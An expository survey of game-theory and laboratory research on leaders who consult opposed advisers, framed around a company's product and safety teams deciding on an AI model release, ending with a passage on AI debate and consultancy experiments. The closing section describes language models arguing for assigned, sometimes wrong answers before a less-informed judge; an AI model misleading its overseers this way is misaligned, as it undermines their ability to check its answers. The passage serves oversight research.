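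In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts considered a less suspicious leader. According to *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), an unsophisticated leader in the 1986 model learns only what the advisers show her and draws no conclusions from what they leave out. Opposed advisers can make up for this. Suppose the state is 0.5. If she is about to pick 0.45, the head of product prefers 0.5, so he proves the state to her. If she is about to pick 0.55, the head of safety does the same. Any wrong decision is too low for one of them or too high for the other, so one of them always wants to correct her. This holds even if the advisers are extremists, and also when the decision is simply whether to release.

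A second adviser also helps a leader who doesn't know which way the first one leans. Suppose a single adviser proves that θ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the leader picks 0.5. The adviser gets exactly what he wants if he saw 0.4 and has a bias of 0.1, or if he saw 0.6 and has a bias of −0.1. Mezzetti finds that full disclosure is never an equilibrium when the adviser might lean either way, and that advisers benefit from keeping their leanings secret. If the leader hears two fully informed advisers and knows they are opposed, she doesn't need to know which way each one leans, because the one who dislikes her mistake will correct it.

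### When an adviser may have found nothing

These arguments fail if an adviser may have no evidence and can't prove he has none. Cabau and Li (2022), in *Verifiability and effective persuasion*, give the example of an accountant who can prove he found an error in a company's books. If he reports no errors, the board can't tell whether he found nothing or is hiding something. They also describe Hyun Song Shin's 1994 result that if an adviser may be uninformed, there is no equilibrium in which he always tells the whole truth.

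Suppose a test shows for certain whether a model has a dangerous capability, and the leader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it does. The test gives the product team a result three times in four. Otherwise it breaks down, and the team can't prove that it did. If the head of product reported every result, silence would mean that the test had broken down, and the leader's estimate would stay at 20 percent. But he would then prefer to hide a bad result, because revealing it would raise her estimate to 100 percent.

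He therefore reports only good results. He has no result 25 percent of the time and a bad one 15 percent of the time, so he stays silent 40 percent of the time. After silence, the leader puts the danger at 50 percent, which is too high if the test broke down and too low if it gave a bad result.

Now suppose that the head of safety runs the same test separately, with the same chance of a breakdown, and reports only bad results.

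| Who reports | Chance that the leader learns the truth | Her estimate of the danger if nobody reports a result |
|---|---|---|
| Head of product | 60% | 50% |
| Head of safety | 15% | 6% |
| Both | 75% | 20% |
| One honest team | 75% | 20% |
| Two honest teams | 94% | 20% |

Two opposed teams tell her the truth exactly as often as one honest team would. In 19 percent of cases, at least one team knows the answer and she doesn't. For instance, the safety team's test may have broken down while the product team is withholding a bad result.

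One remedy is to let advisers prove that they have no evidence. Cabau and Li cite a 2003 result by Koessler that this makes full revelation possible again. In the example, a tamper-proof log of every test run would be enough proof.

Letting the advisers question each other is less reliable. In Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, two opposed parties gather evidence and choose what to show a court. Each may then question the other to persuade the court that the other is withholding something. Fluet and Lanzi find that such questioning makes the court's decisions worse unless there are appropriate safeguards.

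### The burden of proof

If neither adviser proves anything, the leader still has to decide, and the adviser who loses in that case bears the burden of proof. In the example, both teams are equally likely to have a result, so silence from both leaves her estimate at 20 percent. If the product team got a result 95 percent of the time, silence from both would raise her estimate to 56 percent. She would suspect the head of product more, because he would almost certainly have had a good result to show if the model were safe.

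The burden also depends on what each adviser can prove. A drug company can prove that its drug has a side effect but not that it has none, as Cabau and Li point out. Dangerous capabilities may be similar. The safety team can demonstrate one by getting the model to use it, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the capability is absent. If only danger can be proved, the head of product can't prove anything that helps his case, and the leader learns only what she would have learned from the head of safety alone.

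Cabau and Li model a panel of experts who share a bias and each hold one piece of evidence about a leader's yes-or-no choice. If the experts can prove only facts that go against their bias, and their views differ enough from the leader's, she always does what she would have done without them. If they can prove the facts that favour their side, she can learn everything they know. A leader therefore gains most from consulting advisers who can prove the points in their own favour.

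### Why one investigator searches only one side

Finding evidence takes work, and a company may struggle to write a contract that rewards good evidence. Basing pay on the decision is easier, as when a lawyer earns more for winning. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, used this difference to explain why organisations appoint people to argue for one side instead of asking a neutral person to investigate both.

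Suppose a company plans a limited release. Evidence of demand would justify a wider one, and evidence of misuse would justify a narrower one. If the leader sees both kinds of evidence or neither, she keeps the limited release. Each search lowers the searcher's payoff by 1 and succeeds with probability 0.6.

First, suppose the company hires one neutral investigator and pays him a bonus if his evidence changes the plan. If he searches one side, he earns the bonus with probability 0.6. If he searches both, he earns it only if exactly one search succeeds, with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The second search takes effort and lowers his chance of a bonus, because it may turn up evidence that cancels what he already has. A larger bonus makes searching both sides even less attractive. Paying him when the plan stays the same doesn't help either, since he could earn that money by doing nothing.

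In general, if a search succeeds with probability x, the second search changes his chance of a bonus from x to 2x(1 − x), which is an increase only if x is below 1/2. When x is 1/2 or more, no payment based on the decision will make him search both sides. When x is lower, a large enough bonus will, but it is expensive. At x = 0.4, the second search raises his chance only from 0.40 to 0.48, so the bonus must be at least 12.5. With that minimum bonus, the company pays him 6 on average for work that costs him 2.

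Now suppose the company hires two advocates and gives each a bonus only if the decision moves his way. An advocate who doesn't search never gets the bonus. One who does gets it if he succeeds and his opponent fails, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A bonus of 1/0.24, or about 4.17, is enough to make him search. Each advocate then earns 1 on average, which just covers his effort, and the company pays 2 on average for both searches. The figures are the same at x = 0.4.

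Hoppe and Kusterer (2011) tested the idea experimentally in *Conflicting tasks and moral hazard*. Two conflicting tasks both received effort significantly less often when one person was in charge of them than when two people had one each.

The advantage of advocates depends on the pay scheme. If the company could pay about 1.67 for each piece of evidence, whatever the leader then decided, one investigator would search both sides for the same total cost as advocates would.

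### What advocates hide

The calculation assumes that nobody hides evidence. If the neutral investigator could hide it, he would be willing to search both sides for a bonus of about 4.17, because he would get the bonus whenever he found any evidence. But 36 percent of the time he would find evidence on both sides and show the leader only one piece, and she would change a plan that she should have kept.

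Advocates, by contrast, may withhold evidence that hurts their own case. While looking for demand, the head of product may come across customers who are misusing the model, and he has no reason to mention them. If the head of safety finds nothing, the leader keeps the limited release when she should have narrowed it. A more impartial investigator would have had some reason to tell her about the misuse. Advocates produce more evidence than one investigator, but the leader may not see all of it. This matters most when each side often comes across evidence that helps the other.

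### Searching in turn

Beniers and colleagues extend the model to searches that take time. Suppose evidence for a side exists with probability 0.8, and a week's search finds it with probability 0.75 if it exists, so the first week's search again succeeds with probability 0.6. Both advisers are meant to search for two weeks, and the head of product finds evidence in the first. The head of safety can now get a limited release at best, so he will keep searching only if that outcome also earns him a bonus. But he would also receive this bonus when neither side finds anything, even if he did no work. With bonuses large enough to keep both advisers searching, each earns about 1.27 more than his effort costs him.

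The company can avoid this extra pay if the head of product searches for one week and the head of safety searches the week after. It sees the first result before it sets the second bonus, so it can reward the head of safety for restoring the limited release if the head of product found something, and for narrowing it if not. But each side then gets only one week to search. If each gets two weeks in turn, the extra pay comes back, though it is only 0.6 each, and the decision takes twice as long.

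Having experts search in turn can also save effort when the choice is yes or no. Beniers and colleagues describe a 1995 model by Rotemberg and Saloner in which a firm leans towards extending its existing production, while its sales department wants a new product. The sales department searches for evidence first, and the production department searches only if sales finds some. By the same logic, a leader who would hold back a model unless persuaded otherwise could ask the product team for its case first. If it has none, the safety team doesn't need to look for a rebuttal.

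### When one side has more to gain

Advocates may also differ in how much they search. In his dissertation, Kusterer analyses a firm that wants a proposal approved and a regulator that wants it rejected. Each can search for evidence on three issues. He assumes that the regulator gains less from winning, because its staff earn fixed wages while the firm hires lawyers and consultants on incentive contracts. In one equilibrium, the firm searches all three issues and the regulator searches none.

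The judge in this equilibrium knows that the regulator hasn't looked. If each piece of evidence exists with probability 1/2, she estimates that the regulator would have found 1.5 pieces on average, so she approves the proposal only if the firm finds at least two. The regulator therefore wins half the time without doing any work, but the judge has to guess what the evidence against the proposal is. Kusterer suggests limiting the decision to fewer issues so that the weaker side can keep up. If a product team has far more staff and larger bonuses than a safety team, a shorter list of questions might give the leader more balanced evidence.

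Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, in *Information Gatekeepers*, find a similar imbalance when two adversaries pay for public evidence. When one adversary's search costs rise, that adversary collects less evidence and the other collects more. In their laboratory test, people behaved much as the theory predicted, though they made mistakes about 15 percent of the time.

### When revealing or hiding evidence is costly

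Even after an adviser has found evidence, revealing it can be costly. He may have to give away a trade secret or pay lawyers to sort through documents. Hiding evidence can be costly too. In 2015, US regulators fined Honda $70 million for not reporting hundreds of death and injury claims. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, show that adding a second adviser makes the first reveal less if revealing is costly and more if hiding is costly.

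For example, suppose the leader initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The head of product wants her to think it is safe, and the head of safety wants her to think it is unsafe. They run different tests, and each has a result with probability 0.8. Taken alone, a result gives a probability that the model is safe, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The head of product reveals results above some cutoff and hides the rest. A cost of 0.1 is as bad for him as a fall of ten percentage points in the leader's estimate.

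| Cost to each adviser | Head of product's cutoff, alone | His cutoff when the head of safety also reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for revealing | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 for hiding | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Suppose revealing a result has a drawback for the adviser, and a head of product has a result of 0.42. He knows that silence would lower the leader's estimate to 0.32. When he is the only adviser, that drop is just enough to make revealing worthwhile. But if the head of safety also reports, the head of product expects the safety team's evidence to move the leader's estimate, on average, from 0.32 back towards 0.42, because he believes his own result. Silence then harms him less, so he hides more.

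If an adviser loses something by hiding his result, the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. At his cutoff of 0.22, his silence leaves the leader with an estimate of 0.32, which is too optimistic. He expects the other team's evidence to lower her estimate, so he gains less by hiding his result and reveals more. Both effects depend on the information the second adviser brings, and Kartik and colleagues find them whether the two advisers lean in opposite directions or in the same one.

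In this example, the leader is better off with both advisers even if they lose something by revealing evidence, because the safety team's evidence is worth more to her than what the head of product now hides. But Kartik and colleagues show that when revealing evidence carries such a loss, adding an opposed adviser can leave her worse off. So can reducing the loss or making an adviser more likely to have evidence. If advisers instead lose something by hiding evidence, an additional adviser always helps her. That is a good argument for punishing people who conceal test results, since the penalty also makes a second adviser more valuable. The same economists had applied this idea in 2017 to advisers who must first pay for their evidence, and competition can reduce how much they contribute there too.

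### When lying is possible but costly

Advisers can fake much of what they say, but only with some effort or risk. A head of product might present a misleading analysis, for example, but it would take him time and could damage his reputation. In Vaccari's model of a yes-or-no choice, two advisers with opposing biases both know the true state, and each incurs a penalty that grows with the size of his lie.

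In the earlier yes-or-no example, the leader's threshold is 0.5 and the head of product's is 0.3. Lowering the head of safety's from 0.8 to 0.7 puts the two advisers' thresholds equally far from the leader's. Each adviser's penalty for lying equals the amount by which the report distorts θ, so reporting 0.6 when θ is 0.4 carries a penalty of 0.2. Vaccari finds that when the advisers mirror each other like this, the leader should follow the one whose report is further from her own threshold of 0.5.

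If θ is 0.42 and the head of safety reports it truthfully, the head of product has to claim more than 0.58 to get a release. The penalty for that lie would be at least 0.16, but he would gain only 0.12 from the release, so he tells the truth. If θ is 0.45, he needs a lie of just over 0.10 and would gain 0.15, so he has a reason to lie. The head of safety then has a reason to exaggerate too, since a lower report would force the head of product into a bigger lie with a bigger penalty. In equilibrium, both are unpredictable, sometimes telling the truth and sometimes lying by varying amounts.

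In this example, both advisers always tell the truth if θ is below 0.433 or above 0.567. The leader can make a mistake only between those points, where mistakes do little harm. Her average gain is at least 0.1206, compared with 0.105 from cheap talk and 0.125 if she knew θ. If the penalty for lying were five times as large, she could make a mistake only between about 0.482 and 0.518.

Vaccari proves that some lying occurs in every equilibrium. In some equilibria the leader still always makes the right choice, but he rejects these as implausible because they require her beliefs to jump after small changes in the reports. In the more plausible equilibria, she infers from conflicting recommendations that the truth is somewhere in between and that at least one adviser is lying. She then sets the burden of proof according to what each adviser wants and how much he loses by lying. An adviser who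 loses little by lying should have to make a more extreme claim to convince her.

Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, also find that when falsifying evidence is costly, each party distorts it less if both testify than if only one does. But testifying also has a fixed cost, and the arbiter cares about both accuracy and expense. He hears both parties if the fixed cost is low, one if it is moderate and neither if it is high.

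The possibility of lying also weakens the case for relying on opposed advisers instead of a neutral inquiry. In 1998, Shin compared adversarial trials, in which the two sides supply the evidence, with inquisitorial ones, in which the judge investigates. He found that the adversarial procedure is always better when evidence can be fully checked, but suspected this might not hold otherwise. Vaccari confirms that the inquisitorial procedure may be better when the parties can misreport at a cost.

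## Laboratory experiments with two biased advisers

In theory, a leader with two opposed advisers may learn everything or nothing, depending on what everybody expects. Experimenters test which outcome people reach. They draw the state at random, show it to two students who play the advisers, and pay everybody according to the decision that a third student makes after reading the advisers' reports. In most of these games, a second adviser helped the leader much less than he could have in theory. Leaders learned a great deal from two advisers, but they learned nearly as much from one.

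### Two opposed advisers and one number

Battaglini and colleagues tested the models in which advisers report at the same time. They had 320 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology play the main games and 233 more play variations. In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a number from 0 to 100 and showed it to the advisers. One adviser wanted a decision above that number and the other wanted one equally far below it, by 10 points in some sessions and 20 in others. Each adviser reported a number by clicking on a line, and the leader saw both reports and clicked on her decision. Everybody then saw the computer's number and what the others had done. Players kept the same role throughout, but the computer put them in new groups every round. In other sessions, the leader heard from only one adviser.

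These biases correspond to 0.1 and 0.2 on the earlier scale from 0 to 1, and squared losses are 10,000 times as large.

| Leader's average loss | Bias of 10 | Bias of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 833 | 833 |
| One adviser, best equilibrium | 308 | 608 |
| One adviser, in the laboratory | 134 | 383 |
| Two advisers, if she ignores conflicting reports | 53 | 427 |
| Two advisers, full revelation | 0 | 0 |
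| Two advisers, in the laboratory | 94 | 307 |

When the bias was 10, leaders with two advisers avoided 89 percent of the loss from deciding alone, and leaders with one adviser avoided 84 percent. When the bias was 20, the figures were 63 and 54 percent.

The second adviser therefore reduced the loss by 30 percent at the smaller bias and by 20 percent at the larger one. Neither reduction was statistically significant, but the test had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit, so the results are consistent with both no benefit and a worthwhile one. Players in the same session influence each other, so Battaglini and colleagues treat each independent group of players as one observation, which leaves only four per treatment. With four, their one-sided test reaches the 5 percent level only if leaders with two advisers do better in at least 15 of the 16 possible comparisons between groups.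 They did better in 12 at a bias of 10 and in 13 at a bias of 20.

Neither of the rival equilibria describes these games well. Under full revelation, the leader would lose nothing at either bias, but the actual loss more than tripled when the bias doubled from 10 to 20. In their 2017 revision, Battaglini and colleagues therefore favor Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, in which the leader ignores conflicting reports and loses more as the biases grow. But the leaders lost more than that equilibrium predicts at the lower bias and less at the higher one, and the advisers' reports did not closely match either theory's predictions.

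### How far the advisers exaggerated

In more than 95 percent of rounds, the adviser who wanted a higher decision named a number above the state and his opponent named one below it. If each had named the decision he wanted, their reports would have been at most 20 points apart at a bias of 10 and 40 points apart at the larger bias. The actual gaps averaged 48 and 75. Even at the smaller bias, the upward-biased adviser reported a number within half a point of the state only 6 percent of the time, and his opponent almost never did.

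Opposite exaggerations partly cancel out, so a leader can do fairly well by averaging the two reports. Suppose both advisers exaggerate by 40. When the true state is 50, they report 90 and 10, and the average is exactly right. But when the true state is 80, the upward-biased adviser can't report more than 100, while his opponent reports 40, so the average is 70, which is 10 too low. A leader who knew how much they exaggerated would ignore the report of 100 and add 40 to the other one.

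She has no such remedy when the reports are 0 and 100. At a bias of 20, some advisers reported 100 at states not far above 20, and some reported 0 at states not far below 70. That pair of reports could therefore come from states across about half of the scale, so 50 is a sensible response.

### The confusion effect

Battaglini and colleagues give a different reason for the second adviser's small benefit. When two reports conflict, some leaders seem to ignore both and choose 50, as they would without advice. Leaders who hear a single adviser rarely ignore him. Battaglini and colleagues call this the confusion effect and suggest that theorists have overlooked this drawback of consulting more people.

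Leaders with two advisers chose a number within half a point of 50 in 4 percent of rounds when the bias was smaller and in 11 percent when it was larger. The state was that close to 50 in only about 1 percent of rounds. Leaders with one adviser chose the midpoint less often, although the difference was significant only at a bias of 20.

The effect probably explains only a small part of the loss, because leaders often chose the midpoint when it was nearly right. In an earlier draft, Battaglini and colleagues report that leaders with a bias of 20 chose a number between 49 and 51 in 31 percent of rounds when the state was between 40 and 60, and in 18 percent when it was between 20 and 80. If the states were evenly spread, midpoint choices in the wider range added only about 20 points to the average loss of 307. Most of the loss seems to have come from leaders who responded to the reports but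 misjudged them. A choice of 50 doesn't prove confusion, since a leader who averages reports of 0 and 100 makes the same choice as one who ignores them.

### A leader who can only accept or refuse

Battaglini and colleagues also tested the closed rule, with a status quo of 50. One adviser made the proposal and the other could only comment. A company would use this rule if its head could accept the product team's release plan or keep the current arrangements, but not write her own plan.

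Under this rule, the leader's loss was 131 at a bias of 10 and 368 at a bias of 20, almost the same as when one adviser spoke and she could choose freely. At the smaller bias, she ended up with almost exactly the decision that the adviser who made the proposal wanted in about 60 percent of rounds, and with the one that was best for her in 3 percent.

The leader did much better when the commenting adviser reported a range for the state instead of a single number. At a bias of 10, her loss fell to 75, significantly below the 134 with one adviser and a free choice. At a bias of 20, her loss was 351, not significantly below the corresponding 383. A second adviser can therefore help under a restrictive rule if the biases are moderate, though the two setups differ in both the number of advisers and the leader's freedom to choose.

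### Why one adviser was nearly enough

A second adviser can add less if the first has already revealed most of the answer. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, adding an opposing adviser with a bias of 10 lowers the leader's loss by 255 points, from 308 to 53. In the laboratory, the leader lost only 134 points with a single adviser, so a second could not have lowered the loss by that much.

In many games with one adviser, experimenters have found overcommunication, meaning that advisers reveal more than the theory predicts. The advisers report a number that rises with the state, rather than naming an interval as predicted, and the leader learns something from it almost everywhere on the scale. In Battaglini and colleagues' experiment, a single adviser with a bias of 20 was still least informative at the end of the scale he favoured. For states between about 60 and 100, many of the leaders'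 decisions clustered around 80.

Minozzi and Woon (2019), in *The limited value of a second opinion*, found the same pattern when advisers spoke in turn, as they do in Krishna and Morgan's model. They varied the number of advisers, the size of their biases, and whether the advisers leaned in the same or opposite directions. Leaders did no better with a second opinion under any of these arrangements. The advisers' messages differed across arrangements, but leaders extracted the same amount of information each time, and more than the theory predicts.

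Minozzi and Woon attribute this to what they call naive exaggeration. Each adviser exaggerates in the direction he favours, and the leader allows for this. If a head of product usually adds about 15 points, a leader who hears 65 can infer a state of about 50 without asking the head of safety. In the Crawford–Sobel model, the adviser would respond to any such discount by exaggerating more, but the students apparently did not increase their exaggeration enough to make their reports uninformative.

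In Minozzi and Woon's account, the leader reads exaggerated advice competently, so another adviser has little left to tell her, whereas in Battaglini and colleagues' account of the confusion effect, she fails to use the useful information that the second adviser brings. Both may be partly right, but midpoint choices contributed little to the loss, which favours Minozzi and Woon's account.

*Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) reports that Bayindir and colleagues (2020) found no significant overcommunication with two advisers, whether they spoke at the same time or in turn. Overcommunication means revealing more information than theory predicts.

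### Students, strangers and small stakes

A company should be careful about concluding that it doesn't need a second adviser. That result depends on the first adviser being more candid than his interests require, and a common explanation for this is that people dislike lying. The students in Hong Kong earned about US$16 on average for an hour and a half, including a show-up fee. A product head whose bonus or career depends on a release has much more to gain from misleading his leader. If he reveals less than the students did, a second adviser with the opposite bias could add more than in the experiment.

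The players were also strangers who changed groups every round, so they had no reputation to protect. Heads of product and safety work with the same leader for years, so she can remember who misled her and they can learn how she reacts to disagreement. When Battaglini and colleagues kept the same players together for a whole session, none of their findings reversed, although some comparisons gained or lost statistical significance. But thirty rounds in an afternoon are a poor substitute for a working relationship, in which people can also ask questions and check answers.

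Finally, both advisers knew the state exactly, as in the models being tested. So none of these games measures how much a leader would lose by ignoring a safety team whose test results nobody else had seen.

### When the leader does not know the biases

In the games above, the leader knew which way each adviser leaned and by how much. In 2016, Minozzi and Woon published an experiment in which two advisers knew their own biases but the leader did not know them. The advisers reported at the same time about a state on a single scale.

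Advisers again exaggerated less than would have served them best, and so revealed more than theory predicts. But they exaggerated more as the game went on, and their messages became less informative. Minozzi and Woon found that models in which people reason only a few steps ahead, or learn gradually from what others do, only partly explained this behaviour. The advisers knew that they had to exaggerate, but they responded too weakly to their own biases and to what their opponents had done before.

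Albertazzi and colleagues describe the result of this experiment as close to full revelation. That may be a fair summary of how much the leaders learned overall, but the trend matters more to an organisation that will consult the same advisers repeatedly. Inexperienced advisers may be informative because they have not yet learned how much they can get away with exaggerating.

### Two issues and how the leader divides them

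Battaglini's theory gives more reason for optimism when a decision has two dimensions, because the leader can then follow each adviser in the direction where that adviser has no reason to lie. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) tested this with 249 students at New York University.

The state was a pair of points, one on Circle A and one on Circle B, each measured in whole degrees, which gives 360 × 360 = 129,600 possible states. Vespa and Wilson used circles because they have no ends, so no pair of reports can point to an impossible state. Each group had a Blue adviser, a Red adviser and a leader. Both advisers saw the state and recommended a point on each circle, and the leader then chose a point on each. A player earned $20 if the decision was exactly what they wanted and $8 less for every 45 degrees it was off, down to a minimum of $5. Two randomly chosen rounds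 counted for payment.

Each player spent five rounds in each role. In the last five rounds of the main sessions, everyone was a leader and received advice that other groups had recorded earlier. The advisers no longer gained or lost anything, so a leader had no reason to be kind to them.

The treatments differed only in the directions of the biases. In the simplest one, Blue agreed with the leader about Circle A and wanted her to go 60 degrees too far on Circle B. Red agreed with her about Circle B and wanted her to go 60 degrees too far on Circle A. In the other two treatments, Vespa and Wilson rotated the biases so that each adviser disagreed with the leader on both circles. The biases remained at right angles to each other and about as large as before, so in theory the leader could still learn everything.

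| Blue's bias (A, B) | Red's bias (A, B) | Share of the possible gain that leaders achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0°, 60° | 60°, 0° | 77% |
| −30°, 50° | 50°, 30° | 56% |
| −45°, 45° | 45°, 45° | 39% |

Here 0 percent means a leader did no better than if she had ignored the advice, and 100 percent means she always found the state. Leaders chose the exact state in 58 of the last 240 decisions in the simplest treatment, and in 1 of 665 decisions in the two rotated treatments.

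Throughout, the advisers mostly exaggerated in the direction of their own bias, so in the simplest treatment they were nearly honest about the circle on which they agreed with the leader. When both advisers were biased on both circles, their reports became noisier but still contained most of the information the leader needed.

For the last row of the table, suppose the state is 100° on Circle A and 200° on Circle B. Blue exaggerates by 40° and recommends 60° and 240°. Red exaggerates by 60° and recommends 160° and 260°. The advisers push in opposite directions on Circle A, so the 100° gap between their reports is the sum of their exaggerations. They push in the same direction on Circle B, so the 20° gap is the difference. Two numbers that add up to 100 and differ by 20 must be 60 and 40. The leader can then correct either report to find the exact state.

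Almost no leaders reasoned like this; they treated the circles as two unrelated problems. When the advisers pushed in opposite directions, leaders averaged their reports, giving more weight to the less biased adviser. When both pushed the same way, leaders commonly started from the report that looked less exaggerated and subtracted a fixed amount. These rules are reasonable for a single issue. But in the last row of the table, the best response to a gap on one circle is to move the decision on the other by half as much, and leaders adjusted by close to zero. Vespa and Wilson calculate that noise in the advice explains at most half of what leaders lost when the conflict was rotated. Most of the rest came from the failure to connect the circles.

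The simple rules work when each adviser is unbiased on one issue, because the leader then only has to follow each adviser on the issue where he is unbiased. In the simplest treatment, about a quarter of the leaders did exactly this in all of the last five rounds, and more than half came very close on average.

Vespa and Wilson suggest that whoever sets the terms of a debate could use this by dividing the decision into issues on which one side or the other is neutral. If the product team is biased only about access and the safety team only about safeguards, it would help the leader to keep those two questions separate. If both teams have a stake in both questions, she could in principle work out the facts with the equations from Battaglini's model. But people do not seem to do that calculation in their heads, so somebody would have to design the questions and combine the answers for her.

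Even the favourable arrangement can work less well when the possible states are limited. Vespa and Wilson describe an experiment by Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) whose baseline closely resembled Vespa and Wilson's simplest treatment and gave results consistent with full revelation. Leaders learned significantly less when Lai and colleagues changed the possible states and messages so that an adviser could make the two reports jointly impossible, a problem Ambrus and Takahashi had identified in theory.

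Lai and colleagues also found that leaders made better-informed decisions with two advisers than with one. The comparisons in which a second adviser helped less than hoped all come from games with a single issue, where theory also predicts the most difficulty.

### When lies cost money

Albertazzi and colleagues tested a yes-or-no decision in which advisers could lie, but lying was expensive. They recruited 192 students at the University of Trento, who played 30 rounds online in 2021 and earned about €12 on average. In each round, a computer drew a whole number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero, and the leader guessed whether it was positive or negative. One adviser always wanted her to guess "positive" and the other "negative".

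The leader received 600 points for a correct guess and 200 for a wrong one. An adviser received 1,200 points if she made the guess he wanted and 400 if she didn't. He lost about 8.3 points for every unit by which his report differed from the true number, so he could lie by up to 96 units and still gain if the lie changed her guess to the one he wanted.

| | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
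| Leader guesses correctly | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Reports that are exactly true | 56.5% | 49.2% |
| Points spent on lying, per group | 86 | 182 |

Adding a second adviser did not significantly change the leader's earnings. Each adviser spent about as much on lying as a single adviser did, so total spending on lying roughly doubled, and the three players together ended up worse off.

With two advisers, leaders' accuracy depended heavily on whether the reports agreed. Leaders guessed correctly 95 percent of the time when both reports had the same sign, but only 49 percent of the time, no better than chance, when the signs conflicted. Together with the overall average, these figures imply that the reports agreed in slightly more than half of the rounds.

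Vaccari's rule for evenly matched advisers is to follow the more extreme claim, which here means guessing the sign of the average report. The percentages in Albertazzi and colleagues' paper imply that this sign was right about 71 percent of the time, so following the rule mechanically would not have improved on what leaders actually did. The advisers had hidden the answer well enough that it would have been hard to find a better way to use their two numbers.

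Overcommunication cannot explain this result. In *Welfare in Experimental News Markets*, an earlier version of the study, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2022) point out that a single adviser revealed less than the most informative equilibrium allows. With one adviser or two, there is an equilibrium in which the leader always guesses correctly. With a single adviser, she guessed wrong 28 percent of the time, so an opposing adviser could have helped her considerably, but adding one made little difference.

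The second adviser didn't help the decision maker, but the cost of lying did. If reports had been free, she would have learned nothing from them in any equilibrium and would have been right half the time.

Competition has worked better where advisers can stay silent but cannot lie. Albertazzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Sheth (2021) in which competing advisers revealed significantly more information than a single adviser did. The people they advised were better off, although some information stayed hidden.

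## Experiments in which opposed sides argue before a judge

In the previous section's games, an adviser could tell the leader little more than a number. Real advisers give reasons, and a leader who doesn't know the answer may still notice that a reason is weak. Management researchers and psychologists have studied for decades whether organised argument improves decisions. More recently, AI researchers have had language models argue before a judge who knows less than the models do.

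### Devil's advocates and opposite assumptions

A devil's advocate attacks a plan without having to offer another one. In dialectical inquiry, one side sets out the assumptions behind a plan, and the other side builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions. A safety team that only reviews the product team's release plan is acting as a devil's advocate. If it has to submit its own release plan, the procedure is closer to dialectical inquiry.

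In 1986, the management researchers David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary discussion, in which groups worked towards a consensus. Groups that used either procedure made better recommendations on a business case and based them on better assumptions. Dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups accepted their decisions more readily and were keener to keep working together.

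Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on devil's advocacy in 1990. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* reports that past research favours both procedures over unchallenged expert advice. Some of this benefit may come from the extra material in a critique of the expert's report, rather than from conflict.

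### Sincere and assigned dissent

Both procedures tell somebody to disagree. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters if the dissenter is sincere. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant discussed a compensation case with what seemed to be three other people, but the experimenters had written their arguments in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some groups the third, person B, argued that it should be high, either as B's true opinion or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases. Participants who faced the devil's advocate mainly thought of more support for what they already believed.

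One possible reason is that they didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore added devil's advocates whose own opinion the group knew. Some agreed with the position they had to argue and some did not. People proposed more and better solutions after hearing a sincere dissenter than after hearing any kind of devil's advocate, even one who believed his assigned position. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't properly argue with somebody who is pretending.

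A head of safety is also appointed and paid to raise objections. He may believe every one of them, but Nemeth and colleagues' result suggests that people may think less hard about an objection if they see objecting as his job. A devil's advocate has to object whether or not the plan is sound, so the leader learns nothing from the fact that he objects. She learns more from a head of safety who is free to support a wide release and sometimes does. A company would probably do better to appoint somebody who already has the concerns than to assign them to whoever is available.

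These experiments don't test the main advantage of appointing an advocate. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, advocates are useful because they search for evidence a neutral investigator wouldn't look for. Nemeth's sincere and assigned dissenters presented the same arguments, so the comparison couldn't show whether an assigned dissenter would have found more evidence.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) compares real dissent with dissent assigned to a devil's advocate among 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. Groups that already agree tend to look for information that supports the option they prefer. Real disagreement within a group of three counteracted this tendency better than a devil's advocate did.

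Real disagreement also helps when each person knows something different, as product and safety teams do. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates. They divided the information so that nobody could identify the best candidate without learning what the others knew. Groups that initially agreed on a worse candidate hardly ever found the best one, while groups that initially disagreed found the best one more often, even when no member had favoured that candidate at first.

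### Debate and consultancy

AI developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and this works badly if the people can't tell which answers are right. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a remedy. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks an answer. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

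Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that the experimenter assigned. The answer is wrong half the time, and the judge must decide whether to believe the adviser.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison. Judges answered hard questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisers could read. Most of the advisers came from New York University's debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software marked genuine quotes so that the judge could trust them. Consultants, who worked alone, had twice the space so that they could present as much per round as two debaters.

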